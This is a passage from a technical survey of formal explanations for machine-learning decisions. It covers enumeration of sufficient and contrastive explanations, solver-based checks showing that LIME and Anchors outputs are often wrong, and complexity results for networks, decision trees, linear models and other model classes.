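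Someone who only wants a smallest sufficient reason can stop after round 3. Any sufficient reason must include a feature from each of the contrastive explanations {2} and {1,4}, which takes at least two features, so none can be smaller than {1,2}. The 2018 paper already used this method, known as the implicit hitting set approach, but without shrinking the counterexamples. After the counterexample 1111, the search would have recorded only that a sufficient reason must contain feature 1 or 2. This is correct but less informative, so the search may need more rounds.

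The method alternates between choosing a set and checking all of its completions, which is the structure of a Σ2p problem. Both steps can require a lot of computation. Finding a smallest set that shares an element with every set in a given list is NP-hard, and the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features.

Enumeration has worked well on models that are easier to query than networks. Ignatiev and colleagues tested it on boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. On five of six datasets, finding every explanation of a decision took between 0.1 and 2.9 seconds on average. On the sixth, a set of German credit records, the average was 16.9 seconds and the slowest decision took 193 seconds. A credit decision had on average 59 minimal sufficient reasons and 67 contrastive explanations. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested 360 decision lists, which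 are ordered sets of if-then rules, and enumerated all explanations for every sample in less than 30 minutes per list. Contrastive explanations averaged at most 2.8 features on any dataset, while sufficient reasons averaged as many as 15.8.

An incomplete list can still be informative. The 2020 paper also examined a boosted-tree model that distinguished real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. Many of its contrastive explanations consisted of a single pixel at the edge of the image. The generator sometimes left grey pixels there, and the model had learned to detect this flaw.

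### When there are too many to list

A complete list of explanations can be too long for any algorithm to write down. The network from the previous section has 40 inputs in 20 pairs and outputs 1 if both inputs in any pair are 1. When all inputs are 0, the output is 0, and guaranteeing it requires fixing one input from each pair. Each pair offers two choices, so there are 2^20 minimal sufficient reasons, more than a million, and all of them are also smallest. There are only 20 contrastive explanations, one for each pair. When all inputs are 1, fixing any one pair guarantees the output, so there are 20 minimal sufficient reasons. Flipping the output requires changing one input in every pair, so there are 2^20 contrastive explanations.

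For any input, a decision tree has no more contrastive explanations than it has paths, because each one consists of the features on which the input departs from a path to the opposite decision. But Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* that there can be exponentially many sufficient reasons, even counting only the smallest. For one image of a handwritten digit, a trained tree had 482,185,073,664 minimal sufficient reasons. The researchers counted these with a compiled circuit, and two that they displayed had few pixels in common. One minimal sufficient reason can therefore reveal little about the others, and later researchers have instead looked for features that appear in some or all of them.

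### Beyond feature lists

The proof of duality relies on very few properties of neural networks, so researchers have extended it to other settings. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) applies it to simple machines that accept or reject strings of symbols, and *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) applies it to formulas about sequences of events.

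*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies the enumeration algorithm to image classifiers, using human-readable concepts in place of pixels. To test a set of concepts, the method erases all the others from the network's internal representation and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Each test takes one run of the network instead of a solver query, which makes the method practical for much larger models. The method assumes monotonicity, which lets it erase all the other concepts at once instead of checking every combination of them. If the assumption fails for an image, a set can pass the test without being a sufficient reason.

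## Checking popular explanation methods with solvers, from 2019

Most people who want to explain a model's decision use tools such as LIME, Anchors and SHAP rather than a solver. These tools run the model on many altered copies of the input and summarize the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016 and Anchors in 2018, and Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. In their general form, the tools only need to run the model, so they also work on models far too large for a solver, but their answers carry no guarantee over all inputs. If a solver can handle the model, it can check such an answer with a single verification query, and researchers began doing this in 2019.

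### What the tools compute

LIME draws random inputs near the one to be explained, runs the model on them and fits a linear function to the outputs. The function's weights are the explanation, and the user chooses how many features it may include. If LIME used all 16 inputs of the four-feature network and counted them equally, the weights would be 0.5 for x1 and x2, 0.25 for x3 and 0 for x4. Feature 4 would get no weight even though it belongs to the minimal sufficient reason {2,4} for the input 0011. Setting x4 to 1 turns the output on for one combination of the other features and off for another, and the two effects cancel in a linear function.

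Anchors returns a rule, such as "if x2 is 0, the output is 0". A rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same decision as the original input. According to *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, nobody can compute precision exactly for an arbitrary model, so the program estimates it by sampling. *MAnchors* (2025) formally defines the goal as finding the rule that covers the most inputs among those whose precision reaches a threshold with high probability. The default threshold is 0.95. If all completions are equally likely, the rule "x2 is 0" has precision 7/8 and fails, while "x1 is 0 and x2 is 0" passes.

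SHAP estimates Shapley scores, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features can be fixed. That effect depends on which other inputs are likely, and SHAP takes those inputs from a sample of data. Twenty features can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways, so the general version of SHAP samples the orders too.

Sampling easily misses rare exceptions. If a rule fails on one completion in a million, a thousand random completions will contain no exception 99.9% of the time.

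### Asking for a counterexample

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) tests LIME and Anchors by treating each explanation as a claim that its features are a sufficient reason for the prediction. A solver checks the claim with a verification query on those features. If it finds a counterexample, the explanation is wrong ("optimistic"). If there is no counterexample and a feature can be dropped without allowing one, the explanation is redundant ("pessimistic"). The remaining explanations are correct and minimal ("realistic").

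The LIME weights above can produce all three results for 0011. A user who asks for one feature might get {2}, which is wrong because of the input 1010. Asking for two gives {1,2}, which is correct, and asking for three gives {1,2,3}, which is redundant.

The models were boosted trees rather than networks, with 50 trees of depth 3 per class. The five datasets were one on income, one on loans, one on reoffending after prison, COMPAS (also on reoffending), and a set of German credit records. The table gives the percentage of answers in each category.

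| Dataset | Inputs | LIME: wrong | LIME: redundant | LIME: correct | Anchors: wrong | Anchors: redundant | Anchors: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 5,579 | 61.3 | 7.9 | 30.8 | 80.5 | 1.6 | 17.9 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0 | 0.4 | 75.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 99.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| COMPAS | 778 | 71.9 | 20.6 | 7.5 | 84.4 | 1.7 | 13.9 |
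| German credit | 1,000 | 85.3 | 14.6 | 0.1 | 99.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Anchors mostly failed because its rules were too short. On the lending data, its rules averaged 1.3 features and minimal sufficient reasons averaged 1.4, so the rules had few features to leave out. On the German data, the averages were 2.2 and 9.0. Across the five datasets, the share of wrong answers rose with this difference in length.

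The researchers gave LIME the number of features in a minimal sufficient reason for the same decision, which helped it somewhat. But LIME's weights describe a linear approximation and are not meant to identify a sufficient set of features. The test therefore shows what happens when someone reads the top features as "the reasons for the decision", which is a natural reading but not what LIME computes.

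### Repairing and trimming answers

A redundant answer is easy to trim with the deletion procedure from the previous section. The procedure normally starts with all features fixed, but here it starts with only those in the answer, so it makes fewer queries. For {1,2,3}, it returns {1,2}.

To repair a wrong answer, the procedure starts with all features fixed and tries to release those outside the answer first, so it tends to keep the features the tool chose. For 0011, it would repair {4} to {2,4} and {1} to {1,2}. The result is always a minimal sufficient reason, but it might not be the one closest to the original answer. Ignatiev and colleagues accept this heuristic because they expect that finding the closest one would be much harder.

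One example is a small model that sorts animals into classes. For a pit viper, which the model labels a reptile, Anchors returned the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad also satisfies this rule, but the model labels it an amphibian. Half of the rule is also irrelevant, because the model's trees never test for hair or teeth. The repaired explanation is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, a tail", which keeps the two original conditions that the model uses.

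On four of the five datasets, checking an answer took less time on average than Anchors took to produce it. Repairs on those four averaged less than half a second. On the German data, repairs took 8 seconds each, or 63 seconds when the repair had to be a smallest sufficient reason.

### Measuring how often a rule fails

One counterexample is enough to make an answer wrong, even if the rule holds for every other input. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured how often Anchors' rules actually fail. They trained binarized networks with about 25 neurons per layer on the income, lending and recidivism data, and translated each network, rule and decision into a Boolean formula. The precision of a rule is then a ratio of two counts:

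precision = (inputs that satisfy the rule and get the same decision) / (inputs that satisfy the rule)

The largest formula had 75,000 variables and 290,000 clauses. Exact counting is infeasible even for small networks, so the researchers used an approximate counter. It randomly divides the solutions into cells of roughly equal size, uses a SAT solver to count the solutions in one cell, and multiplies that count by the number of cells.

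They generated rules for 300 inputs from each dataset. Anchors reported an average precision above 0.99, but the precision found by counting was lower. The table gives the average gap between the two, first over all inputs that satisfy the rule and then over only those that differ from the original in at most half of the remaining features.

| Dataset | Gap, all inputs | Gap, nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|
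| Adult income | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |

On the income data, rules with a reported precision of 0.99 held on average for only about 65% of the inputs they covered. These figures depend on the counter being more accurate than its guarantee, which, with the settings used, is a count within a factor of 1.8 of the true one with probability at least 0.8. The researchers relied on earlier tests in which the error was about 4%.

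Sampling error cannot explain gaps this large. Narodytska and colleagues note that ordinary random sampling would also estimate the precision over all inputs efficiently. The main difference is that Anchors samples altered copies of the original input, whereas the counter gives every combination of values the same weight.

### The defence that only likely inputs matter

This difference is also the best defence of the tools. Nobody designed them to cover every combination of values, and many combinations never occur. The income data include both sex and whether someone is a husband, so a solver's counterexample could be a female husband. The percentages of wrong answers are therefore not error rates for real applicants, and the precision over all inputs may be a poor guide to the precision for people a bank sees.

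Some of the findings survive this objection. The toad is in the animal dataset itself. The gaps for nearby inputs are smaller but still large, although "nearby" is defined loosely and includes unlikely combinations. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) gave a more direct test, using a statistical model of handwritten 3s and 5s to generate plausible images that agreed with a rule. Anchors' rules had a target precision of 0.95, but their precision on these images was well below that.

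The defence also assumes that the tools sample likely inputs. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared standard LIME with a version whose samples respect the rules of network traffic. A score for how well LIME's weights match the model's behaviour changed sign in five of 12 comparisons, including all four with deep networks. For those networks, LIME's average score fell from 0.28 to −0.07, while SHAP's average barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62. LIME's result can therefore depend heavily on whether its samples are realistic. The new version changed both how it drew samples and how it corrected impossible ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

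LIME does better when judged as a linear approximation. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), LIME's linear functions scored about as well as those from an exact solver on seven datasets. But LIME doesn't guarantee that its linear function matches the model's output, even at the input it explains.

### Checks on networks since 2025

Two rules can also contradict each other by giving different decisions for an input that satisfies both. At least one is then wrong for that input, whatever the model does. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) used a SAT solver to search Anchors' rules for such pairs, without needing access to the model. It found them for all 12 combinations of three datasets and four kinds of model. Among pairs of rules with different decisions, between 0.25% and 9.38% overlapped. For a neural network trained on the income data, the share was 3.61%,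 or 3,212 pairs among 597 rules. The solver excluded impossible values, such as a length that is both 17 and above 30, but not unlikely combinations.

For image networks, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) used a verifier to check Anchors' answers on 100 images per dataset. The verifier confirmed 25% as sufficient for handwritten digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. An answer counted as sufficient if the decision held while the free pixels stayed within a set distance of their original values, which is more lenient than requiring it to hold over all images. The test is still worst-case, so an answer can fail because of a change that might never occur in a real photograph. Anchors took about a second or less per image, while the fastest method that guaranteed sufficiency took from two minutes for digits to nearly three hours for traffic signs.

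Anchors can be slow, however. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025), it returned no explanation within 600 seconds for most inputs in two of the datasets. The explanations it did return were sufficient less often than those from networks trained to produce their own.

### Auditing explanations from outside

The solver checks all need the model itself, which a bank or employer may refuse to share. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked what an outside auditor could establish from decisions and explanations alone. The auditor sees a random sample of people, with the decision and explanation each received. Each explanation consists of a region around the person's data and a simple rule meant to match the model inside that region. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad, meaning that the rule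 disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share γ of the region.

To test a rule, the auditor needs other people who fall in the same region. Let λ be the probability that a random person falls in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of decisions an auditor needs grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. With fewer, every auditing method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time on some model and set of explanations. If the smallest region covers one applicant in a million, the auditor needs on the order of a million applicants. Pooling weak evidence from many regions doesn't avoid this, because the proof constructs models that look identical until the auditor has seen enough people in a single region. A second theorem shows that about 1/(λγ²ε²) decisions are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted error, so auditing is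 feasible when regions are large.

Regions tend to shrink as the number of features grows. In the paper's example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives the middle one a different decision from the other two. Around a point on the outer sphere, a large region includes parts of the middle sphere, which curves too much for a linear rule to separate, while a small region contains almost no data. With d features, any linear rule on a ball around such a point is wrong on at least a sixth of the region, or the region has probability at most 3^(1−d), which is less than one in a billion for 20 features.

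This result measures regions by the actual distribution of the data, so the defence about likely inputs does not weaken it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that LIME's regions are also tiny for images, but they did not measure them. Anchors searches for large regions, so they consider its rules auditable on tables with few features, but not on images. Their framework does not cover SHAP, which defines no region. Sufficient reasons also have the problem of tiny regions. If features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, a reason that fixes 30 of them covers about one input in a billion.

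The theorem applies to auditors who cannot choose the inputs. An auditor who could submit invented applications might place them all inside a single region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that audits need someone with more access to the model, and that explanations that pass their test could still mislead in other ways.

Some auditors instead build a stand-in that imitates the hidden model, then explain the stand-in. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) used this method to repeat an audit of Amazon's product recommendations by the news organization The Markup, with two random forests with different settings as stand-ins. SHAP gave contradictory explanations for the two, ranking the features differently.

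## The hardness of the smallest explanation for a network, from 2020

Solvers found minimal sufficient reasons for small networks in under a second, but on larger inputs they ran out of time looking for the smallest ones. Experiments can't show whether a better solver would find both quickly. In 2020, Barceló and colleagues determined the complexity of four questions about ReLU networks with 0/1 inputs.

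| Question about a network | What has to be true | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | every completion gets the same decision | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most k features flip the decision? | for some set of at most k features, some change flips the decision | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | for some set of at most k features, every completion gets the same decision | Σ2p-complete |
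| How many completions get output 1? | (a count) | #P-complete |

Each question belongs to its class for the reasons given earlier. Proving completeness also requires translating a problem already known to be hard into a question about a network.

### Building logic out of ReLU units

The ReLU units for NOT and AND from the first section are enough to copy any Boolean circuit into a network gate by gate. OR does not require a separate unit, because "x1 or x2" means the same as "not (not x1 and not x2)".

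A wire in a circuit may skip over several gates, but a layer in a network receives only the outputs of the layer before it. Barceló and colleagues therefore carry values through the layers in between with units that compute relu(x), which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, and they set the weights of unneeded connections to zero. The network computes the same function as the circuit, and its size is polynomial in the size of the circuit.

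This translation is enough to prove two of the results. A formula is a tautology if it is true for all values of its variables, and deciding whether a formula is a tautology is coNP-complete. We can use explanations to decide this by building the network for the formula and running it on an arbitrary input. If the output is 0, the formula is not a tautology. If the output is 1, the formula is a tautology exactly when the empty set is a sufficient reason for that decision, because the empty set fixes nothing and so is sufficient exactly when every input gets output 1.

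The number of inputs that get output 1 equals the number of assignments that make the formula true, and counting those assignments is the standard #P-complete problem. Barceló and colleagues add that, under standard assumptions, no fast randomized method can estimate this count to within a small percentage for every network. Such an estimate would show whether the count is zero, and so whether any assignment makes the formula true.

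### Flipping a decision with few changes

The proof for the smallest change uses the vertex cover problem. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge, and deciding whether a graph has one with at most k nodes is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues build a network with one feature per node, which outputs 1 when the nodes whose features are 1 form a vertex cover. In the input to explain, every feature is 0, so no node is chosen and the output is 0.

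Take a square with corners 1, 2, 3 and 4. One hidden layer is enough, with a unit for each side:

- relu(1 − x1 − x2)
- relu(1 − x2 − x3)
- relu(1 − x3 − x4)
- relu(1 − x4 − x1)

Each unit is 1 if neither end of its side is chosen, and the network outputs 1 when all four units are 0. Changing a single feature of 0000 leaves two sides uncovered, so the decision stays the same. Changing x1 and x3 covers all four sides and flips the decision. The set {1,3} is therefore both a smallest change and a smallest vertex cover. Because the construction works for any graph, a fast method for finding smallest changes would also find smallest vertex covers quickly.

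### Translating Umans's problem

Barceló and colleagues call most of their proofs routine, but not the one for smallest sufficient reasons. That proof starts from Shortest Implicant Core, a problem Christopher Umans proved Σ2p-complete in 2001. An implicant of a formula is a set of conditions on its variables that guarantees the formula is true. *Directed Ear Anonymity* (2024) gives the problem's input as a formula made of alternatives joined by "or", an implicant of that formula, and a number k. The question is whether k or fewer of the implicant's conditions are enough to guarantee the formula is true.

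The given implicant, or core, resembles an input to explain, and the shorter implicant resembles a sufficient reason for it. But the core may leave some variables unassigned, while an input to a network must give every feature a value.

The four-feature network illustrates why this matters. Its formula has the three alternatives "x1 and x2", "x2 and x3 and x4", and "x1 and x3 and not x4". Let the core be "x2 and x3 and x4" and let k be 2. The correct answer is no, because {2,3,4} is a minimal sufficient reason for 1111, so dropping any of the three conditions breaks the guarantee. Posing the question about the network instead requires choosing a value for x1. Choosing 1 gives the input 1111, which has the sufficient reason {1,2}, so the answer is wrongly yes. Choosing 0 avoids the error in this case, but for some formulas every choice gives the wrong answer.

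Barceló and colleagues prevent explanations of at most k features from relying on variables outside the core. They replace each of these variables with k + 1 copies, write out the formula k + 1 times with a different copy in each version, and build a network that outputs 1 only when every version is true. In the example, x1 becomes three features. Fixing x2 and one copy of x1 at 1 no longer guarantees the output, because another copy could be 0. Fixing x2 and all three copies would guarantee it, but that takes four features.

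The argument is the same for any formula. A set of at most k features can contain copies from at most k of the k + 1 versions, so all the copies in at least one version stay free. Only the core features in the set can guarantee that this version is true, so they must be an implicant by themselves. The network therefore has a sufficient reason with at most k features exactly when the answer to Umans's problem is yes. The new formula stays reasonably short because k + 1 is at most the number of conditions in the core; for any larger k, the answer is trivially yes.

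### Why explaining can be harder than verifying

The questions about changing k features and fixing k features combine "some" and "every" differently. Flipping a decision requires some set of features and some change to them, and naming a changed input specifies both. A sufficient reason requires some set for which every completion keeps the decision, so naming the set does not by itself show that it is sufficient.

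A verification query asks whether a network gives the same decision for every input in a region. Finding a smallest sufficient reason also requires choosing a candidate reason before making such a query, which moves the problem up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, from coNP to Σ2p. If P equalled NP, both problems would be solvable in polynomial time.

Finding a minimal sufficient reason does not involve this extra level, because the deletion procedure makes one verification query per feature and never backtracks. If a procedure could find a smallest sufficient reason with polynomially many queries, every problem in Σ2p would be solvable with polynomially many NP queries, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

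For a digit image of 784 pixels, the deletion procedure's 784 queries took under a minute on average in the 2018 experiments. Testing every set of ten pixels to find out whether any ten are enough would take about 2.3 × 10^22 queries, or some 50 trillion years at the same speed. The minimal sufficient reasons in those experiments contained about 500 pixels. To prove by brute force that a 500-pixel reason is the smallest, a solver would have to reject more than 10^221 sets of 499 pixels.

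The implicit hitting set method avoids testing every set by using each counterexample to rule out many of them, and it may need only a few rounds on some networks. But the theorem means that no method can be both correct and fast on every network unless P equals NP. Looking for a nearly smallest reason instead doesn't avoid the problem in general, because even approximating the smallest size to within certain large factors is Σ2p-hard.

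### Real-valued inputs and bounded neighbourhoods

Many networks take real numbers as input, such as an income or the brightness of a pixel. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved that finding a smallest sufficient reason for such networks is still Σ2p-complete.

With real numbers, a set has infinitely many completions, and writing down a counterexample might take an unlimited number of digits. The proof therefore uses a list of which ReLU units are on as evidence, instead of a counterexample. Once this list is fixed, every unit is a linear function of the input, and linear programming can quickly find a counterexample that fits the list or establish that none exists. The list is short, so checking a set stays in coNP.

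For example, the set {2,4} is sufficient for the input 0011 of the four-feature network if inputs are limited to 0 and 1, but not if they can be any real numbers. With x2 at 0 and x4 at 1, h2 equals x3 − 1. Setting x1 to 0 keeps the other two units off, so the output is 1 once x3 reaches 2.

Such extra counterexamples would invalidate the 2020 hardness proof, so Bassan and colleagues add units that remove them. For each feature x, the new units compute | |x − 1/2| − 1/2 |, which is zero if x is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. If any of these values is positive, the new network returns the decision being explained. Only 0/1 inputs can then be counterexamples, and the sufficient reasons are the same as before.

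A weaker requirement is that the decision holds while each free feature stays within a distance ε of its current value. Bassan and colleagues proved that this version is Σ2p-complete too. Their proof sets ε above 1, so that the neighbourhood contains every 0/1 input, but rescaling extends it to the smaller values of ε that matter for images. If one divides all the inputs by 100 and multiplies the weights on them by 100, the same proof works for any ε above 0.01. The resulting network reacts strongly to tiny changes, however. A trained network may be much steadier around a typical image, and its verification queries may be easier as a result.

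The complexity falls if each free feature can take only one value, such as black for every free pixel. Checking a set then takes one run of the network, and Bassan and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set is NP-complete. But the guarantee is much weaker. For the input 1111 of the four-feature network, with free features set to 0, the set {1,3} passes the test because 1010 gets output 1. It is not a sufficient reason, since 1011 gets output 0.

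### Restricting explanations to realistic inputs

Another way to ask for less is to ignore counterexamples that would never occur, such as the female husband in the income data. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, studied whether this makes explanations easier to compute. They add a detector π, a second model that outputs 1 for realistic inputs, and call a set S sufficient if

∀z: if π(x on S, z elsewhere) = 1, then f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x)

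Explanations can become shorter under this definition. For the input 0011 of the four-feature network, the only counterexample to {2} is 1010. If the detector rejects 1010, feature 2 is a sufficient reason by itself.

Finding the smallest set is no easier in the worst case, because a detector may accept every input, which gives back the original problem. For networks it is also no harder, because one can merge a network and its detector into a single network that gives every unrealistic input the same decision as x, and then explain the merged network. The problem therefore remains Σ2p-complete.

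A detector can make simpler models much harder to explain. Amir and colleagues proved that explaining a model among realistic inputs is at least as hard as explaining the detector, even if the model itself is trivial. To explain the decision of some network g on x, let the model f accept only x, and let the detector accept exactly the inputs on which g gives a different decision from the one on x. Then f rejects every input that the detector accepts, so these inputs are the counterexamples for both f and g. The sufficient reasons for f among "realistic" inputs are therefore the sufficient reasons for g.

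This detector rejects x, which would be odd in practice, since people want explanations for real cases. The proof would still work if the detector accepted x, because that wouldn't change any answer. An input is never a counterexample to its own decision.

Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree is NP-complete, but it becomes Σ2p-complete when a network is the detector. Finding the smallest change takes polynomial time for a single linear classifier, but it is NP-complete when another linear classifier is the detector. One classifier can require a weighted sum to be at least some number, and the other can require it to be at most that number. Satisfying both means finding features that add up to an exact total, which is a well-known NP-complete problem.

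These proofs rely on detectors that can encode arbitrary logic. Amir and colleagues suggest that particular approximations of the realistic inputs might be easier to compute with. A plain list is one example. If the realistic inputs are a bank's past applicants, one pass through the list is enough to check whether a set of features is sufficient. Finding a smallest sufficient set means choosing as few features as possible so that the applicant differs, on at least one of them, from everyone on the list who got the other decision. This is a hitting-set problem, so it is NP-complete. However, the explanation is not guaranteed to hold for applicants who are not on the list.

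### Networks with few layers

Barceló and colleagues point out that all their hardness results for networks hold even with a small, fixed number of layers, and depth makes a difference only on a finer scale of complexity.

The vertex cover network needed one hidden layer, and two are enough for the proof about smallest sufficient reasons. The first layer has a unit for each alternative in each version of the formula. The second has one unit per version, which computes relu(1 − s), where s is the number of true alternatives in that version. This unit is 1 if the version is false and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 when all the units in the second layer are 0. Its weights are small whole numbers, so limiting the precision of the weights doesn't make the problem easier either.

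### What the theorem leaves open for a trained network

These proofs use networks constructed to encode graphs and formulas rather than networks trained on data. They therefore don't show how common hard cases are among trained networks, or whether a particular network has any. Bassan and colleagues note that their results don't directly apply to the running time of methods that use heuristics.

For a particular decision, there may be a short argument that a sufficient reason is smallest, like the earlier one for {1,2} on the input 0011. In general, if a program finds m contrastive explanations that don't overlap, no sufficient reason can have fewer than m features. If every decision had such an argument, the problem would be in coNP. The theorem makes that very unlikely, but the decisions of a trained network might often have such arguments.

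The two-part structure that makes the problem hard persists even when the explanation is very short. *The Parameterized Complexity of Reasoning Problems Beyond NP* (2013) proves that when the explanation length k is small compared with the formula, Shortest Implicant Core is complete for ∃^k∀*, a class of problems that combine k choices with a check over all cases. Trying every short explanation is also slow. A 784-pixel image has about 80 million sets of three pixels, and checking them all at 0.07 seconds each would take 65 days. Checking all sets of four would take about 35 years.

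The 2018 experiments are consistent with this account but do not confirm it. The search for smallest sufficient reasons was often manageable on the small datasets. Its failure on digit images could be due to slow verification queries, the number of possible sets, or both.

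## Explanation cost across model classes, and whether it measures interpretability, from 2020

An obvious response to the hardness results for neural networks is to use a simpler model when explanations are needed. Many practitioners consider decision trees and linear models interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable. In 2020, Barceló and colleagues examined whether the difficulty of computing explanations supports this view by comparing linear classifiers and decision diagrams with neural networks on the same questions.

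Other researchers have since extended the comparison to most common kinds of model. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that compare an input with stored examples. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, which combine the votes of several models.

### Four questions about each kind of model

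The table covers models with 0/1 features. P means that an algorithm answers the question in polynomial time. The last two questions are in their yes-or-no form, with a limit on the number of features.

| Model | Is this set sufficient? | Find a minimal sufficient reason | Is there a sufficient reason this small? | Is there a change this small? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | P | P | P | P | Barceló and colleagues, 2020 |
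| Naive Bayes | P | P | P | P | Ignatiev and Marques-Silva for the second question; the rest follow from the linear row |
| Additive model | P | P | P | P | follows from the linear row |
| Monotone model | P | P | NP-complete | NP-complete | argument below |
| Decision tree | P | P | NP-complete | P | Barceló and colleagues, 2020; Audemard and colleagues for the second question |
| Free decision diagram | P | P | NP-complete | P | Barceló and colleagues, 2020; the second follows from the first |
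| Nearest neighbour, one vote | P | P | NP-complete | NP-complete | Barceló and colleagues, 2026 |
| Nearest neighbours, three or more votes | coNP-complete | NP-hard | Σ2p-complete | NP-complete | Barceló and colleagues, 2026 |
| Decision list | coNP-complete | NP-hard | Σ2p-complete | NP-complete | Ignatiev and Marques-Silva; Audemard and colleagues; the third follows from Bassan and colleagues |
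| Random forest | coNP-complete | NP-hard | Σ2p-complete | NP-complete | Bassan and colleagues; Audemard and colleagues for the second question |
| Boosted trees | coNP-complete | NP-hard | Σ2p-complete | NP-complete | as for random forests |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | NP-hard | Σ2p-complete | NP-complete | Barceló and colleagues, 2020; Audemard and colleagues for the second question |

None of these cells is open, although a finer classification of ensembles, given below, does have an open one.

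The complexity of checking whether a set is a sufficient reason (first column) limits the complexity of finding a smallest one (third column). If checking takes polynomial time, finding a smallest sufficient reason is at worst NP-complete, because the set itself is a proof that can be checked in that time. In every row where checking is coNP-complete, finding a smallest one rises to Σ2p.

### Models that add up points

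Suppose a lender gives applicants 4 points for a steady job, 3 for owning a home, 2 for a clean payment record and 1 for savings, and approves anyone with at least 5 points. An applicant with all four has 10 points and is approved. In the worst case, the features left open add no points, so a set of features is sufficient exactly when its points add up to at least 5.

Sorting the features by points and taking the highest first gives a smallest sufficient reason. The job alone gives 4 points, and the job and the home together give 7, so two features are enough and one is not. The same order gives a smallest change. Losing the job leaves her with 6 points, and losing the home as well leaves 3, so two changes flip the decision.

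The method works for any linear classifier. For an input with output 1, the importance of a feature is its weight if the feature is 1, and minus its weight if the feature is 0. Barceló and colleagues proved that if some set of k features is sufficient, so is the set of the k most important ones. This is because fixing a more important feature in place of a less important one never increases how much the unfixed features can lower the weighted sum.

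In naive Bayes classifiers, the points are the amounts that features add to the log odds. An additive model sums a separate function of each feature and compares the total with a threshold. With 0/1 features, each function takes two values, and the difference between them acts as a weight. With continuous features, checking a set means finding the worst value of each open feature's function. This is easy if the function is a short list of steps, but it may be hard if the function is a deep network.

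For linear classifiers, counting the completions that get output 1 is much harder than the other questions. Barceló and colleagues proved that it is #P-complete, by reduction from counting the selections of items that stay within a weight limit. This hardness depends on large weights; if the weights are small whole numbers, an algorithm can count quickly by keeping running totals, as in the compilation of single neurons. Even with large weights, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count to within any chosen percentage, which is not possible for networks under standard assumptions.

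Monotone models share only some of the properties that make linear models easy to explain. In a monotone model, raising a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. So when the output is 1, checking whether a set of features is sufficient takes one run of the model, with every feature outside the set at 0, the worst case. The deletion procedure can therefore find a minimal sufficient reason with one run per feature.

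Finding a smallest one is harder, because the features no longer have a fixed importance to sort by. The vertex cover network from the previous section is monotone, since adding a node to a cover leaves it a cover. The smallest changes that flip its output from the all-zero input are the smallest vertex covers. On the all-one input, the smallest sufficient reasons are also the smallest vertex covers, so both questions are NP-complete.

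### Trees are easier than lists of rules

On a decision tree, one can check whether a set of feature values is a sufficient reason by following the branches that agree with it, but finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues proved this by a reduction from the dominating set problem on directed acyclic graphs, which asks for a small set of nodes with an edge from the set to every node outside it.

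A shorter argument uses vertex cover again. For the square with corners 1, 2, 3 and 4, the tree has one feature for each corner and one feature, called a switch, for each side. Every feature is 0 in the input to explain. The tree tests the switches one after another and outputs 0 if all of them are 0. At the first switch that is 1, it tests the two corners of that side and outputs 1 only if both are 1.

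The output can become 1 through a particular side only if its switch and both its corners are free. A sufficient reason must therefore fix at least one of these three features for every side. It never needs to fix a switch, because fixing one of the side's corners works equally well and may also work for another side. So the smallest sufficient reason is the same size as the smallest vertex cover, which is two for the square. This tree has only 12 decision nodes, and for other graphs the number grows in proportion to the number of edges.

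A decision list can encode satisfiability, even though it looks at least as simple as a tree. It is a series of if-then rules in which the first match decides the output, so an input reaches a later rule only if it matches none of the earlier ones. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva start with a formula made of clauses that must all be true, and write a rule for each clause that outputs 0 when the clause is false. For example, the clause "x1 or x2 or not x3" is false only when x1 and x2 are 0 and x3 is 1, so its rule is "if x1 is 0, x2 is 0 and x3 is 1, output 0". A default rule at the end outputs 1. Some input therefore gets output 1 exactly when the formula can be true.

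For a tree, the same question can be answered by checking the leaves once, because every path without repeated tests has some input that follows it. For a list, the question is NP-complete.

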